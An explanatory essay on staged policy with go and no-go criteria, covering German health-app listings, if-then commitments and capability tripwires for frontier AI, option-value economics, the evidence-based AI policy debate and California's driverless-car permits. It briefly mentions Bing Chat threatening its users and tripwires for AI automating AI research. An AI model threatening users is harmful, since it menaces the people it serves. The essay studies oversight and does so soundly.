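# Staged AI policy with go and no-go criteria set in advance

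## What a staged policy with go and no-go criteria is

A staged policy moves from one step to the next only when evidence meets criteria that its makers set in writing in advance, called go and no-go criteria. A full design also covers what happens if the evidence is unclear, late or missing. Medicine has tested drugs this way for decades, moving them from small trials to larger ones. Since about 2023, AI companies, researchers and legislators have tried to apply the method to AI systems, whose dangers are harder to measure than a drug's side effects.

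### A complete gate

Germany's statutory health insurers pay for some medical apps, including ones for depression, back pain and diabetes. To qualify, an app must be listed in a directory kept by BfArM, the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices. Few manufacturers can prove at the outset that their app helps patients, so lawmakers created a provisional listing in 2019. To get one, a manufacturer must show that the software is safe and protects patients' data, give a plausible reason to expect a benefit, and submit a study plan from an independent institution. The insurers then pay for the app while the manufacturer collects this proof of benefit. The detailed rules are in Gesetze im Internet's *§ 139e Verzeichnis für digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen; Verordnungsermächtigung*, the official text of the section as of August 2020.

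The trial listing is a *stage*: a period in which a defined set of activities or rules is in force. It ends at a *gate*, the decision point between two stages, where someone compares the evidence with criteria fixed beforehand. BfArM has three months to decide once the evidence is complete. The *measure* is what BfArM assesses, in this case a medical benefit or an improvement in how patients receive care. The *threshold* is the value of the measure at which a criterion is met. Strauch and Broich (2025), both BfArM officials, write in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen aus regulatorischer Sicht* that the manufacturer must normally show a statistically significant and clinically relevant difference from not using the app.

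A *branch* is the action the policy takes after a given result, which may be to advance, hold, retreat or stop. An app that reaches the threshold advances to a permanent listing. If the proof falls short but the results make later proof more likely than not, BfArM can hold the app on trial for up to twelve more months. Otherwise it removes the app from the list. The manufacturer may then apply again only after a year and with new evidence, and cannot have a second trial.

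The *default* is what applies while people gather the evidence, or if none arrives. During the German trial, the insurers pay the price the manufacturer sets. If the proof never comes, the app leaves the directory. Missing evidence therefore favours the manufacturer until the *backstop date* and the insurers after it. A backstop date is a fixed date on which a stage ends or begins, whatever the evidence shows. For the apps, it falls no later than 24 months after the trial listing.

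By the end of 2025, 60 apps had entered on trial. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of the insurers who pay for them, reported that of the 50 apps decided on, 34 had become permanent and BfArM had removed 16. The other 10 were still pending. About one in five of the apps that became permanent did so with a narrower scope than they started with, which is a partial retreat.

The backstop date has been less reliable, because courts can delay its enforcement. In October 2024, after 24 months, BfArM removed a migraine app from the directory because it saw no proof of benefit. The manufacturer won an interim court order that restored the app's trial listing, and the app stayed in the directory until another court decision in January 2026, more than three years after it was first listed.

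A gate can produce a *false go*, which is advancing when one should not have, or a *false no-go*, which is holding back when one should have advanced. There is some reason to suspect false goes among the German apps. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications on the evidence behind the permanent listings. One of these covered 39 randomised trials, 29 of which either had no blinding or gave no information about it. Many studies also compared the app's users with patients on a waiting list. People who know they have the new treatment, and whose comparison group gets nothing, may report feeling better for reasons that have little to do with the software. False no-goes are harder to find because an app that has lost its listing has few users left to study.

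### Arrangements that resemble a gate

Many laws take effect in stages without any go or no-go criteria. The EU's AI Act, for example, is phased in by calendar date, regardless of what anyone learns in the meantime. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), it already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

A pilot is closer to a staged policy, because it produces evidence. But a pilot with no decision attached ends in a report, and officials who dislike the result can shelve it. Teams that run large clinical trials often guard against this by setting a traffic-light rule before the first patient enrols, which ties the results of the opening phase to a decision about whether to continue. For example, a team might carry on if it recruits at least 80 per cent of its target number of patients, draw up a rescue plan if it recruits between 50 and 80 per cent, and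 consider stopping if it recruits less than 50 per cent.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It has a backstop date but no criteria to be met before then, so legislators may renew the law for any reason, including habit.

The last of these lookalikes matters most in AI policy. The AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI both set a threshold for compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, to decide which models their rules covered. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues objected in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024) that no solid evidence supported the numbers. Even a well-founded threshold only determines which models the law covers. It applies before anyone has examined what a given model can do, and no finding about the model moves the policy forward or back. A compute threshold becomes part of a gate when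 crossing it triggers a test and what happens next depends on the result.

### Gates on the technology and gates on the policy

The German gate applies to a product and leaves the rules unchanged. A manufacturer must meet a condition before its product can be listed permanently. A gate on an AI model would work the same way. The developer would have to meet a condition before releasing the model or continuing to train it.

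Other gates change the law itself. A government might require developers to report certain test results every quarter, widen the requirement if the results cross a set threshold, and drop it if two years of reports turn up nothing. These gates open because of a finding about the world, and can do so even if the developer's conduct stays the same.

The app scheme shows that a policy can have criteria for individual products but none for the policy itself. Section 139e specifies what BfArM should do with an app that fails, but not the failure rate at which the trial route itself should close. GKV-Spitzenverband now wants lawmakers to abolish that route. It points to the 16 removals and to the almost €8 million that insurers paid, with no right to a refund, for the first year of apps that later failed. Supporters can point to the 34 apps that passed. Without a figure agreed in 2019 for how many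 failures would be too many, both sides can cite the same count, and the insurers have an obvious interest in concluding that the scheme has failed.

Incentives differ as well. A manufacturer whose product is held back at a gate has good reason to pay for the study needed to get through. When evidence would tighten a rule, the companies best placed to produce it may prefer that it never appears, so someone else has to gather it. "Go" can also mean adopting a stricter rule rather than releasing a technology, in which case a false go burdens people with a rule they did not need instead of exposing them to a harmful product.

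### If-then commitments

People disagree about how large the risks of AI are, how much rules would reduce or delay its benefits, and who should decide. These disagreements came up in 2024 in the fight over SB-1047, a California bill on the safety of *frontier models* (AI models among the most capable of their time). One response was to agree on what to do if a danger arose, instead of arguing about when it would.

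An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or risk appears. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and set it out at length in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. In his version, a developer commits to having a set of safeguards in place if a model has a stated capability, and to delaying release or development if the safeguards are not ready. By the time the primer was published, three companies had published safety frameworks along these lines.

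Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it for harm, but a capable enough model could give it to anyone with access. He calls the capability that triggers the commitment a *tripwire*. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to advise someone with a general education and no special training well enough that they would have a substantial chance of making a catastrophic weapon if they tried.

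Crossing it requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal it, because anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep the model. In practice, Karnofsky writes, this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

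Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is the hard part. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and see how many succeed, which nobody can responsibly run. Karnofsky goes through the substitutes, from the most telling to the cheapest:

- harmless laboratory tasks of comparable difficulty
- sessions in which a human expert plays the part of the model, to learn where advice makes the most difference
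- plain question-and-answer tests

Each is a *proxy measure*, something measurable that stands in for what one cares about. On tests that take little effort to run, such as sets of easy questions, a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it. To allow for this, and for skills that testers fail to draw out, a commitment can include a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest that the capability is close. Anthropic's first framework, for example, called for new tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

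Compared with the German gate, the commitment has a measure, a threshold and branches, but no backstop date. By default, development continues until a test shows a warning sign. A pause then lasts until the safeguards are ready, however long that takes. Karnofsky allows early voluntary commitments an escape clause in case a rival that has made no such commitment is about to pull ahead.

Karnofsky hoped that the format would appeal to people on both sides of the argument over timing. Someone who expects the capability soon gets safeguards soon, and someone who expects it in the distant future or never has agreed to little more than testing. That seems right, but the two still have to agree on the threshold, and the same disagreement can resurface there. Karnofsky concedes that people who think the dangers are huge and imminent will probably find the scheme too lax, since no test can fully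 rule out a capability. He also considers it a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

### Choosing the tripwires

Companies gave little explanation of how they picked the capabilities in their frameworks. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published in December, Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply the reasoning. He proposed that a good tripwire describes a capability exactly enough for someone to design a test for it. The capability should be part of a plausible account of how harm would happen, and it should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The potential damage should also be very high, with some real likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

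His remaining condition is that the safeguards be difficult. If a cheap measure would remove a danger, a developer can take it now without a gate. If-then commitments are worth their complexity where protection is expensive or takes long preparation. The damage must also stay high even after society reacts. That might exclude AI-assisted fraud, for example, because banks would strengthen their defences after the first incidents.

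Six candidates remained: two on chemical and biological weapons, two on cyberattacks, one on mass persuasion, and one on research on AI. A model would cross the last threshold if it could do all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or if it made AI capabilities improve dramatically faster than they had in 2022–2024.

For each candidate capability, Karnofsky sketched a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to check. He argues that the developer should respond to this uncertainty by assuming a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and acting accordingly.

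The list is based on conversations with company teams, government institutes and subject experts, and on rough damage estimates. No item is backed by a detailed public analysis, and Karnofsky offers the list as a starting point for argument. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial stake, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### A blueprint for governments

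Karnofsky's commitments set conditions for proceeding with the technology. In the same month as his primer, Bommasani and colleagues proposed something closer to conditions for adopting policies. They wanted researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that maps conditions that may arise in society to candidate policy responses. A condition could be a capability, as with Karnofsky, or a demonstrated harm.

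They planned to get there through a series of meetings with four milestones: classifying the risks, researching each one, classifying possible interventions, and then writing the blueprint. The research would focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. In the meantime, they asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted any far-reaching law. This request is part of a wider dispute over whether to act early or wait.

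The appeal is much the same as that of if-then commitments. Two people who disagree about how likely AI is to increase large-scale cyberattacks may still agree on how a government should respond if it does. But the 2024 document sets no thresholds and doesn't pair any condition with a response. In July 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group returned to the subject and noted that fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use if-then protocols. Most of their recommendations were about producing better evidence, and they left the link between evidence and action to future work.

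Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that the blueprint closely resembled Karnofsky's proposal. Under both plans, restrictions begin only when evidence warrants them, and until then companies only have to prepare a plan and test their models regularly. People disagree about who should write and enforce the commitments. Some would leave both to the companies, while others want governments to write the commitments and impose them. SB-1047 took a middle course, in which companies would write their own commitments and be legally bound by them.

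Transformer favoured the middle course, on the grounds that companies under competitive pressure break voluntary promises and that nobody yet knew enough to put particular tripwires into law. The drawback is that each company chooses its own threshold. The argument for passing at least the framework early is based on *lead time*, the time between deciding on a measure and its taking effect. If lawmakers start work only once a model has crossed a tripwire, and then need 24 months, the rule may come too late to matter.

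## Deciding whether to act now, wait or proceed in stages

Long lead times are a reason to start early, but a government that starts early can commit too soon. It may adopt an expensive rule against a risk that turns out to be small, then find the rule hard to undo once companies have paid to comply. A government can also make the opposite mistake and keep asking for better evidence until the harm occurs. Staging is worthwhile only if the benefit of reducing these two errors outweighs the extra time and testing it requires. Economists have studied this tradeoff since the 1970s, mostly using forests, factories and pollution as examples.

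### What waiting is worth

Suppose the owner of a forest can clear it for farming now or decide later. The owner knows roughly what the crops would earn but is much less certain of the value of the intact forest, which might contain species of great medical use or nothing special. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average value of clearing with the average value of preserving and picks the larger. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this comparison leaves out the owner's chance to learn what the forest is worth before deciding, which is lost once the forest is cleared.

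The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on this idea in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for the forest. For an owner who has waited, preserving it brings a total of 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary, while clearing it brings 140 in either case. This owner therefore gets 320 by preserving a valuable forest or 140 by clearing an ordinary one, an average of 230 at even odds. An owner who promised at the outset to preserve the forest for ever would get 320 or 60, an average of 190.

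Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let P be the future benefit of preserving and D the future benefit of developing, neither of them known yet, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. The value of keeping the option open is then:

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

In the first term, the owner learns the true values before choosing the better course, while in the second, the owner chooses using today's averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns nothing useful can still make the choice they would have made without the information.

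The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same result for businesses in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see first whether the price of its product rises or falls, and the value of that chance should be counted in the cost of the investment. Fisher proved that the two models are formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only if the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime.

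Delaying a public policy can do permanent damage. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes reasons both to wait and to act early. Because a power company cannot recover the money it spends on cleaning its exhaust gases, there is reason to wait until the rule is clearly needed. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act before there is proof.

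In Pindyck's basic model, the government should adopt a policy once the harm from a unit of pollution passes a critical level. Uncertainty raises this level above the one ordinary cost-benefit analysis would set, by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ is above 1 and shrinks as future harm becomes harder to predict. If γ were 2, the harm would have to be twice as large. The model assumes that none of the policy's cost can be recovered, so the case for waiting weakens if the costs stop when the government repeals the rule. Pindyck also points out that governments rarely have to choose between acting now and never acting, since they can often begin with a limited policy.

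### A worked example

Suppose a rule is worth 100 if a risk is real and −60 if it is not, and the government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the risk is real. Adopting the rule at once is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4, only slightly more than the 0 from doing nothing.

The government could instead run a trial first, at a cost of 5, and adopt the rule only if the trial finds a risk. The trial detects a real risk 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none. The delay loses 20 per cent of the rule's benefit, so a rule that turns out to be needed is now worth 80. The sum becomes:

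- 0.4 × 0.9 × 80 = 28.8 from adopting a rule that is needed
- 0.6 × 0.1 × 60 = 3.6 lost to false alarms
- 5 for the trial

Staging is therefore worth 20.2, about five times as much as acting now. It loses some benefit because the trial takes time and misses one real risk in ten, but it cuts the expected harm of a needless rule from 36 to 3.6.

The ranking of the options depends on how much of the benefit is lost through delay. Staging is better than acting now only if the loss is less than 65 per cent, and it is worse than doing nothing if the loss is above about 76 per cent. The loss can be large when a measure saves lives, as the first malaria vaccine did.

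If a government waited just as long without a trial and learned nothing, it would face the same odds with a less valuable rule, worth 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 60 = −4. It would then be right to reject the rule, although adopting it earlier would have been slightly worthwhile. A government can therefore end up never acting, even though it never decided against the rule.

The ranking also changes with the probability that the risk is real, if everything else stays the same:

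| Probability that the risk is real | Never act | Act now | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −44 | −3.2 |
| 40% | 0 | 4 | 20.2 |
| 70% | 0 | 52 | 43.6 |

Staging is the best choice between about 14 and 60 per cent. Below that range, the trial costs more than it is likely to save. Above it, the trial mostly delays a rule the government already has good reason to want.

This assumes that the government will act on the result. If it ran the trial and then adopted the rule regardless, the whole exercise would be worth −9. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies should adopt AI, makes the same point about pilots. It cites Adner and Levinthal, who warned in earlier work on investment that making decisions in sequence does not by itself create a valuable option. The decision-maker also needs a credible right to go ahead later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real choice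 at the end.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that makes it harder to decide when to act. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, changing the technology has become slow and expensive.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Everyone now knows about these effects, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes a political obstacle, which is that groups with an interest in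 keeping a technology form around it and resist control.

The early internet shows how weaknesses can become entrenched even when warnings come in time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review requested by the state's governor, recounts how engineers designed the network for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already writing about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, but it spread out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day. Policymakers dealt with the incident but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and commercial networks then grew on top of them. This fits only half of Collingridge's dilemma, since people knew of the danger while change was still fairly easy, and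 their mistake was closer to never committing to action.

In the worked example, the dilemma is that a longer trial is more accurate but makes the rule less valuable. A longer trial that made no errors but halved the rule's benefit would be worth 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 15, less than the 20.2 from the quicker trial that makes some errors.

Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects were bound to fail, and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers have neglected other parts of his advice. One is to keep several technical options open, for example by building many small units instead of a few very large ones.

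Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. This objection works against a policy made in complete ignorance. But Croy thinks that for many technologies, if not most, people can predict some effects with some reliability. A staged policy needs at least that much knowledge, because without it nobody could design the trial.

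The example also shows roughly how much easy correction can be worth. Suppose the government adopts the rule immediately, runs the trial alongside it, and repeals the rule if the trial finds no risk. Suppose also that a fifth of the rule's benefits and costs fall within the trial period, and that the costs stop on repeal. This plan is worth 21.7, slightly more than testing first. But if companies had to pay the full 60 at the start and could not recover it, the same plan would be worth −4.2. The case for holding the trial first is therefore stronger when more of a rule's cost is unrecoverable.

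*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the technology itself. People learn about a technology both by using it on a larger scale, which may spread a danger they cannot undo, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits but preserves the option of stopping later. In the model, a firm decides how fast to scale up, and it may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The best policy in this model is a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in.

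Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns. Under their assumptions, this policy is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. That matters because staged policies depend on the government's willingness to follow them later. However, the model has a single firm and a regulator able to enforce the cap, so the result does not account for competition between companies or countries.

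### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047 in September 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Transformer observed that many people calling for "evidence-based policy" doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. They often implied that lawmakers should leave such risks alone until they knew more.

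Bommasani and colleagues, who proposed the blueprint of conditions and responses, took a narrower position that month. They asked for strong evidence only for "highly committal policy", because a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a high bar for evidence favours inaction because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat produced threats against its users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and a system can look safe until it fails, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

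They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. They also note that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 proposal had industry ties that the proposal did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but the case for a high standard has to be judged on its merits.

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

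Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. Some object that the measures would burden developers, but Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. Others worry that the information would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

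The worked example partly supports each side. If the risk has a 40 per cent chance of being real and the rule has irrecoverable costs, getting evidence first is much better, as Bommasani and colleagues want. But Casper and colleagues' complaint is correct when the standard of evidence is too high. If the government insists on proof so strong that false alarms never happen, and the trial then detects only a quarter of real risks, staging is worth 0.4 × 0.25 × 80 − 5 = 3, which is less than acting now with no trial.

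The process rules that Casper and colleagues propose serve the same purpose as the trial in the example. The government could pay up to 21.2 for that trial, more than four times the assumed price, before acting now became the better choice. This is a strong argument for reporting rules, as long as someone reads the reports and may change policy because of them. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible. That seems fair for registration, but less so for some other items on their list, such as independent risk assessments, which take far more work.

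On these numbers, both groups would delay the expensive rule and pay for evidence now, and their actual positions are closer than their dispute suggests. The 2024 proposal already favoured more transparency and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. The California report, which shares several contributors with the proposal, went further and recommended that policymakers also count modelling, historical cases and adversarial tests as evidence, because people can know that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. It also warned that the opportunity to set effective rules may not last.

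The larger disagreement is about how much would be lost by waiting. Someone who expects AI capabilities to improve gradually can reasonably put the loss at 20 per cent. Someone who thinks a sudden leap could make the damage impossible to prevent may put it above 65 per cent, and should then want the rule immediately, even if the evidence is weak.

Arvind Narayanan, who signed the 2024 proposal, and Sayash Kapoor would object to the calculation itself. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any mental task), because there is no past data to check the estimate against. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a figure as exact as 40 per cent. But in the calculation, staging is the best option at any probability between 14 and 60 per cent, so a government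 needs only a rough estimate. Someone who rejects even a rough range has no more reason to wait than to act.

### Which disputes a gate can settle

Suppose two officials disagree about the rule in the example. One puts the chance that the risk is real at 20 per cent and the other at 55 per cent. Adopting the rule now is worth −28 to the first and 28 to the second, so they are unlikely to agree on it. But the first values the trial at 4.6 and the second at 31.9, so both prefer it to acting now or never acting.

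If the trial finds a risk, the two officials should raise their estimates to 69 and 92 per cent, both well above the 43 per cent at which the delayed rule becomes worth adopting. If it finds none, they should lower their estimates to 3 and 12 per cent and drop the rule. In either case they would agree on what to do, although they would still disagree about the odds.

This works only if they agree in advance on how reliable the trial is and what result would count as finding a risk. Otherwise, whoever dislikes the result can dismiss the test as flawed. Scientists do this in adversarial collaborations, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed. Researchers with rival theories design an experiment together and write down, before seeing any data, which results would count against each theory.

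A disagreement about values, by contrast, can persist whatever the trial finds. Suppose two other officials accept the 40 per cent estimate and trust the trial. One puts the cost of a needless rule at 600 instead of 60, because it might delay new medical treatments, so she would reject the rule even if the trial found a risk. Her colleague puts the benefit of preventing the harm at 1,200 instead of 100, and so would want the rule even if the trial found nothing.

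A more accurate trial might settle a disagreement between people who differ over which mistake is worse, because fewer mistakes would leave them less to argue about. But some objections don't depend on how likely the harm is. Someone who believes the state should not restrict research will oppose the rule even if the risk is certain. More testing can't determine whether the state should restrict research, so voters and legislatures have to decide.

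Anyone who calls for more evidence should therefore be able to say what finding would change their mind. Unless they can name one, they are proposing an indefinite wait rather than a stage, even if their request is sincere. People who want rules now should likewise be able to say what result would lead them to relax or repeal those rules. Neither side in the AI dispute has fully done this. Bommasani and colleagues set no thresholds, and Casper and colleagues do not say what findings from their 15 measures should lead to stricter rules or to fewer.

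## Dividing a policy into stages and writing the branches

People who agree on what finding would change their minds still have to decide how much to allow before they have it and what to do if they get it. Suppose a company wants to run 1,000 delivery robots on a city's pavements. For the first stage, the city could allow only 50 robots, limit the robots to one district, or allow the whole fleet only at night. These options differ a lot in what they put at risk and in what the city would learn.

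### What makes a good stage

A good stage limits the harm if things go wrong, can be undone, and produces the evidence needed for the next go/no-go decision. Fifty robots moving at walking pace limit the harm because even a bad fault would injure few people before someone noticed. They are also easy to withdraw, as long as the city can send them all back to the depot overnight, but withdrawing them gets harder once the shops have let their couriers go. Some steps are irreversible from the start. For example, an AI developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall the copies once it has published the weights.

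A stage also has to provide evidence about the next one, which is easier to overlook, and the safest stage often provides the least. The robots would hurt hardly anyone on wide suburban pavements, but the city would learn very little about how they would perform on the crowded shopping street where it plans to send them next. The city could instead send the robots to the shopping street early, each with an attendant who can stop it. It would then have to count every time an attendant steps in, or it would mistake the attendants' skill for the robots'.

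### A branch table

Before the first robot sets out, the city should write down what it will do after each possible result. The figures in the table below are invented, and "incident" means any time a robot hits someone, blocks their way or has to be stopped by an attendant.

| Branch | Result | What the city does |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | After 12 months, at least 60,000 deliveries and no more than 1 incident per 1,000 | Allows 200 robots across the city |
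| Hold | After 12 months, fewer than 60,000 deliveries, or more than 1 incident per 1,000 | Keeps the limit at 50 robots for six more months, once only |
| Retreat | More than 3 incidents per 1,000 in any month, or the conditions for advancing still unmet after the extra six months | Cuts the fleet to 10 robots with attendants until three months in a row have no more than 1 incident per 1,000, then restarts the stage |
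| Stop | More than 3 incidents per 1,000 in any month after a retreat, a retreat that lasts over a year, or an incident that the company concealed | Withdraws the permit and accepts no new application for a year |

If more than one row applies, the city follows the lowest one. Every result then leads to exactly one action, even when the company made too few deliveries for anyone to judge.

The hold and retreat rows take the most thought. Without a time limit on the hold, a company with mediocre results could stay on the pavements indefinitely. The retreat has to be available mid-stage, because the city shouldn't wait until the end of the year to deal with a robot that keeps knocking people over. It also needs to let the company return to the stage it left, since otherwise it only stops the company more slowly. Concealment belongs in the last row because the city relies on the company's reports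 to apply the other rows.

### California's driverless-car permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets driverless cars onto the roads in a similar sequence. It adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026 and summarised them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer first tests its cars with a safety driver, who does the same job as the robots' attendant, and then with nobody at the wheel. It can apply for commercial deployment only after completing both stages of testing.

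Each of the two testing phases requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles. The minimum for heavy trucks, which the state used to exclude, is 500,000 miles per phase, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also explains. A car therefore needs at least 100,000 miles before deployment, and a truck needs at least a million, including 200,000 in California.

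The manufacturer must also prove that it could pay damages after a crash, and submit a safety case, which is a document that explains how the vehicle works and gives evidence on at least 14 areas of safety chosen by the DMV. The DMV will assess the safety cases, with outside experts if necessary. The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that federal regulators have only encouraged manufacturers to submit something similar, and do not approve what they receive.

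These requirements are written down, but the DMV has some discretion over whether to approve an application. It "shall approve" a testing application that is sufficient and meets all the requirements, but it decides what counts as sufficient. It has more discretion over deployment, because the manufacturer's testing must satisfy it that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, and the rules do not define that term. A manufacturer can therefore find out in advance how many miles its cars must drive, but not how well they must perform. The mileage requirement sets a minimum amount of evidence, and 50,000 miles is far too few to show how often rare, serious crashes happen.

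The scheme ties a permit to the conditions in which the manufacturer tested, which is one of its better features. A manufacturer needs a modified permit for seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of the week the cars run. According to Covington, a modification brings further mileage and paperwork requirements. This makes it harder for a company to collect evidence in easy conditions and use it to justify driving in difficult ones.

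Carrying passengers requires separate permission from another agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. Under the commission's scheme in 2023, a company could first get a pilot permit to carry passengers for free, and later a deployment permit to charge fares. Both permits came in versions with and without a safety driver, and the company needed the matching DMV permit first. To charge for driverless rides, it also had to file a passenger safety plan.

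When two agencies run gates for the same cars, one can expand a rollout while the other cuts it back. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted to let Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary) and Waymo (owned by Google's parent company) charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city after several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine.

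### Two retreats

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It left in place the permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company was back at the first stage.

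The DMV said it suspended Cruise's permits mainly because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said the company had not at first shown them the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The suspension had no end date. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps towards getting its permits back and would decide whether Cruise had completed them. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California.

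California's restriction on Waymo three years later was narrower. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred the company from freeways from 11 November. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, so Waymo cannot relabel its freeway trips as tests.

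Nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and the cars hit nothing, but the DMV called the situation an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and attempts to fix the problem (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo went further than the DMV required and stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had been doing it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the company's second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

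The regulations included a retreat branch in both cases. They already let the DMV act on an unreasonable risk, and misrepresentation was a ground for suspending Cruise. The 2026 rules also list an imminent hazard as a ground for revoking a permit, and they allow targeted limits on a fleet's size or on where, how fast and in what weather it drives. But the DMV had to judge for itself whether the facts were bad enough. In Waymo's case it cited "recurring incursions" rather than a set number of them.

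Some of that discretion is hard to avoid. Anyone drafting criteria in 2022 would probably not have thought of a car that pulls over with a person underneath it, and a regulator that could act only on listed events would have had to leave Cruise on the road. A branch table therefore needs a row for dangers that nobody foresaw.

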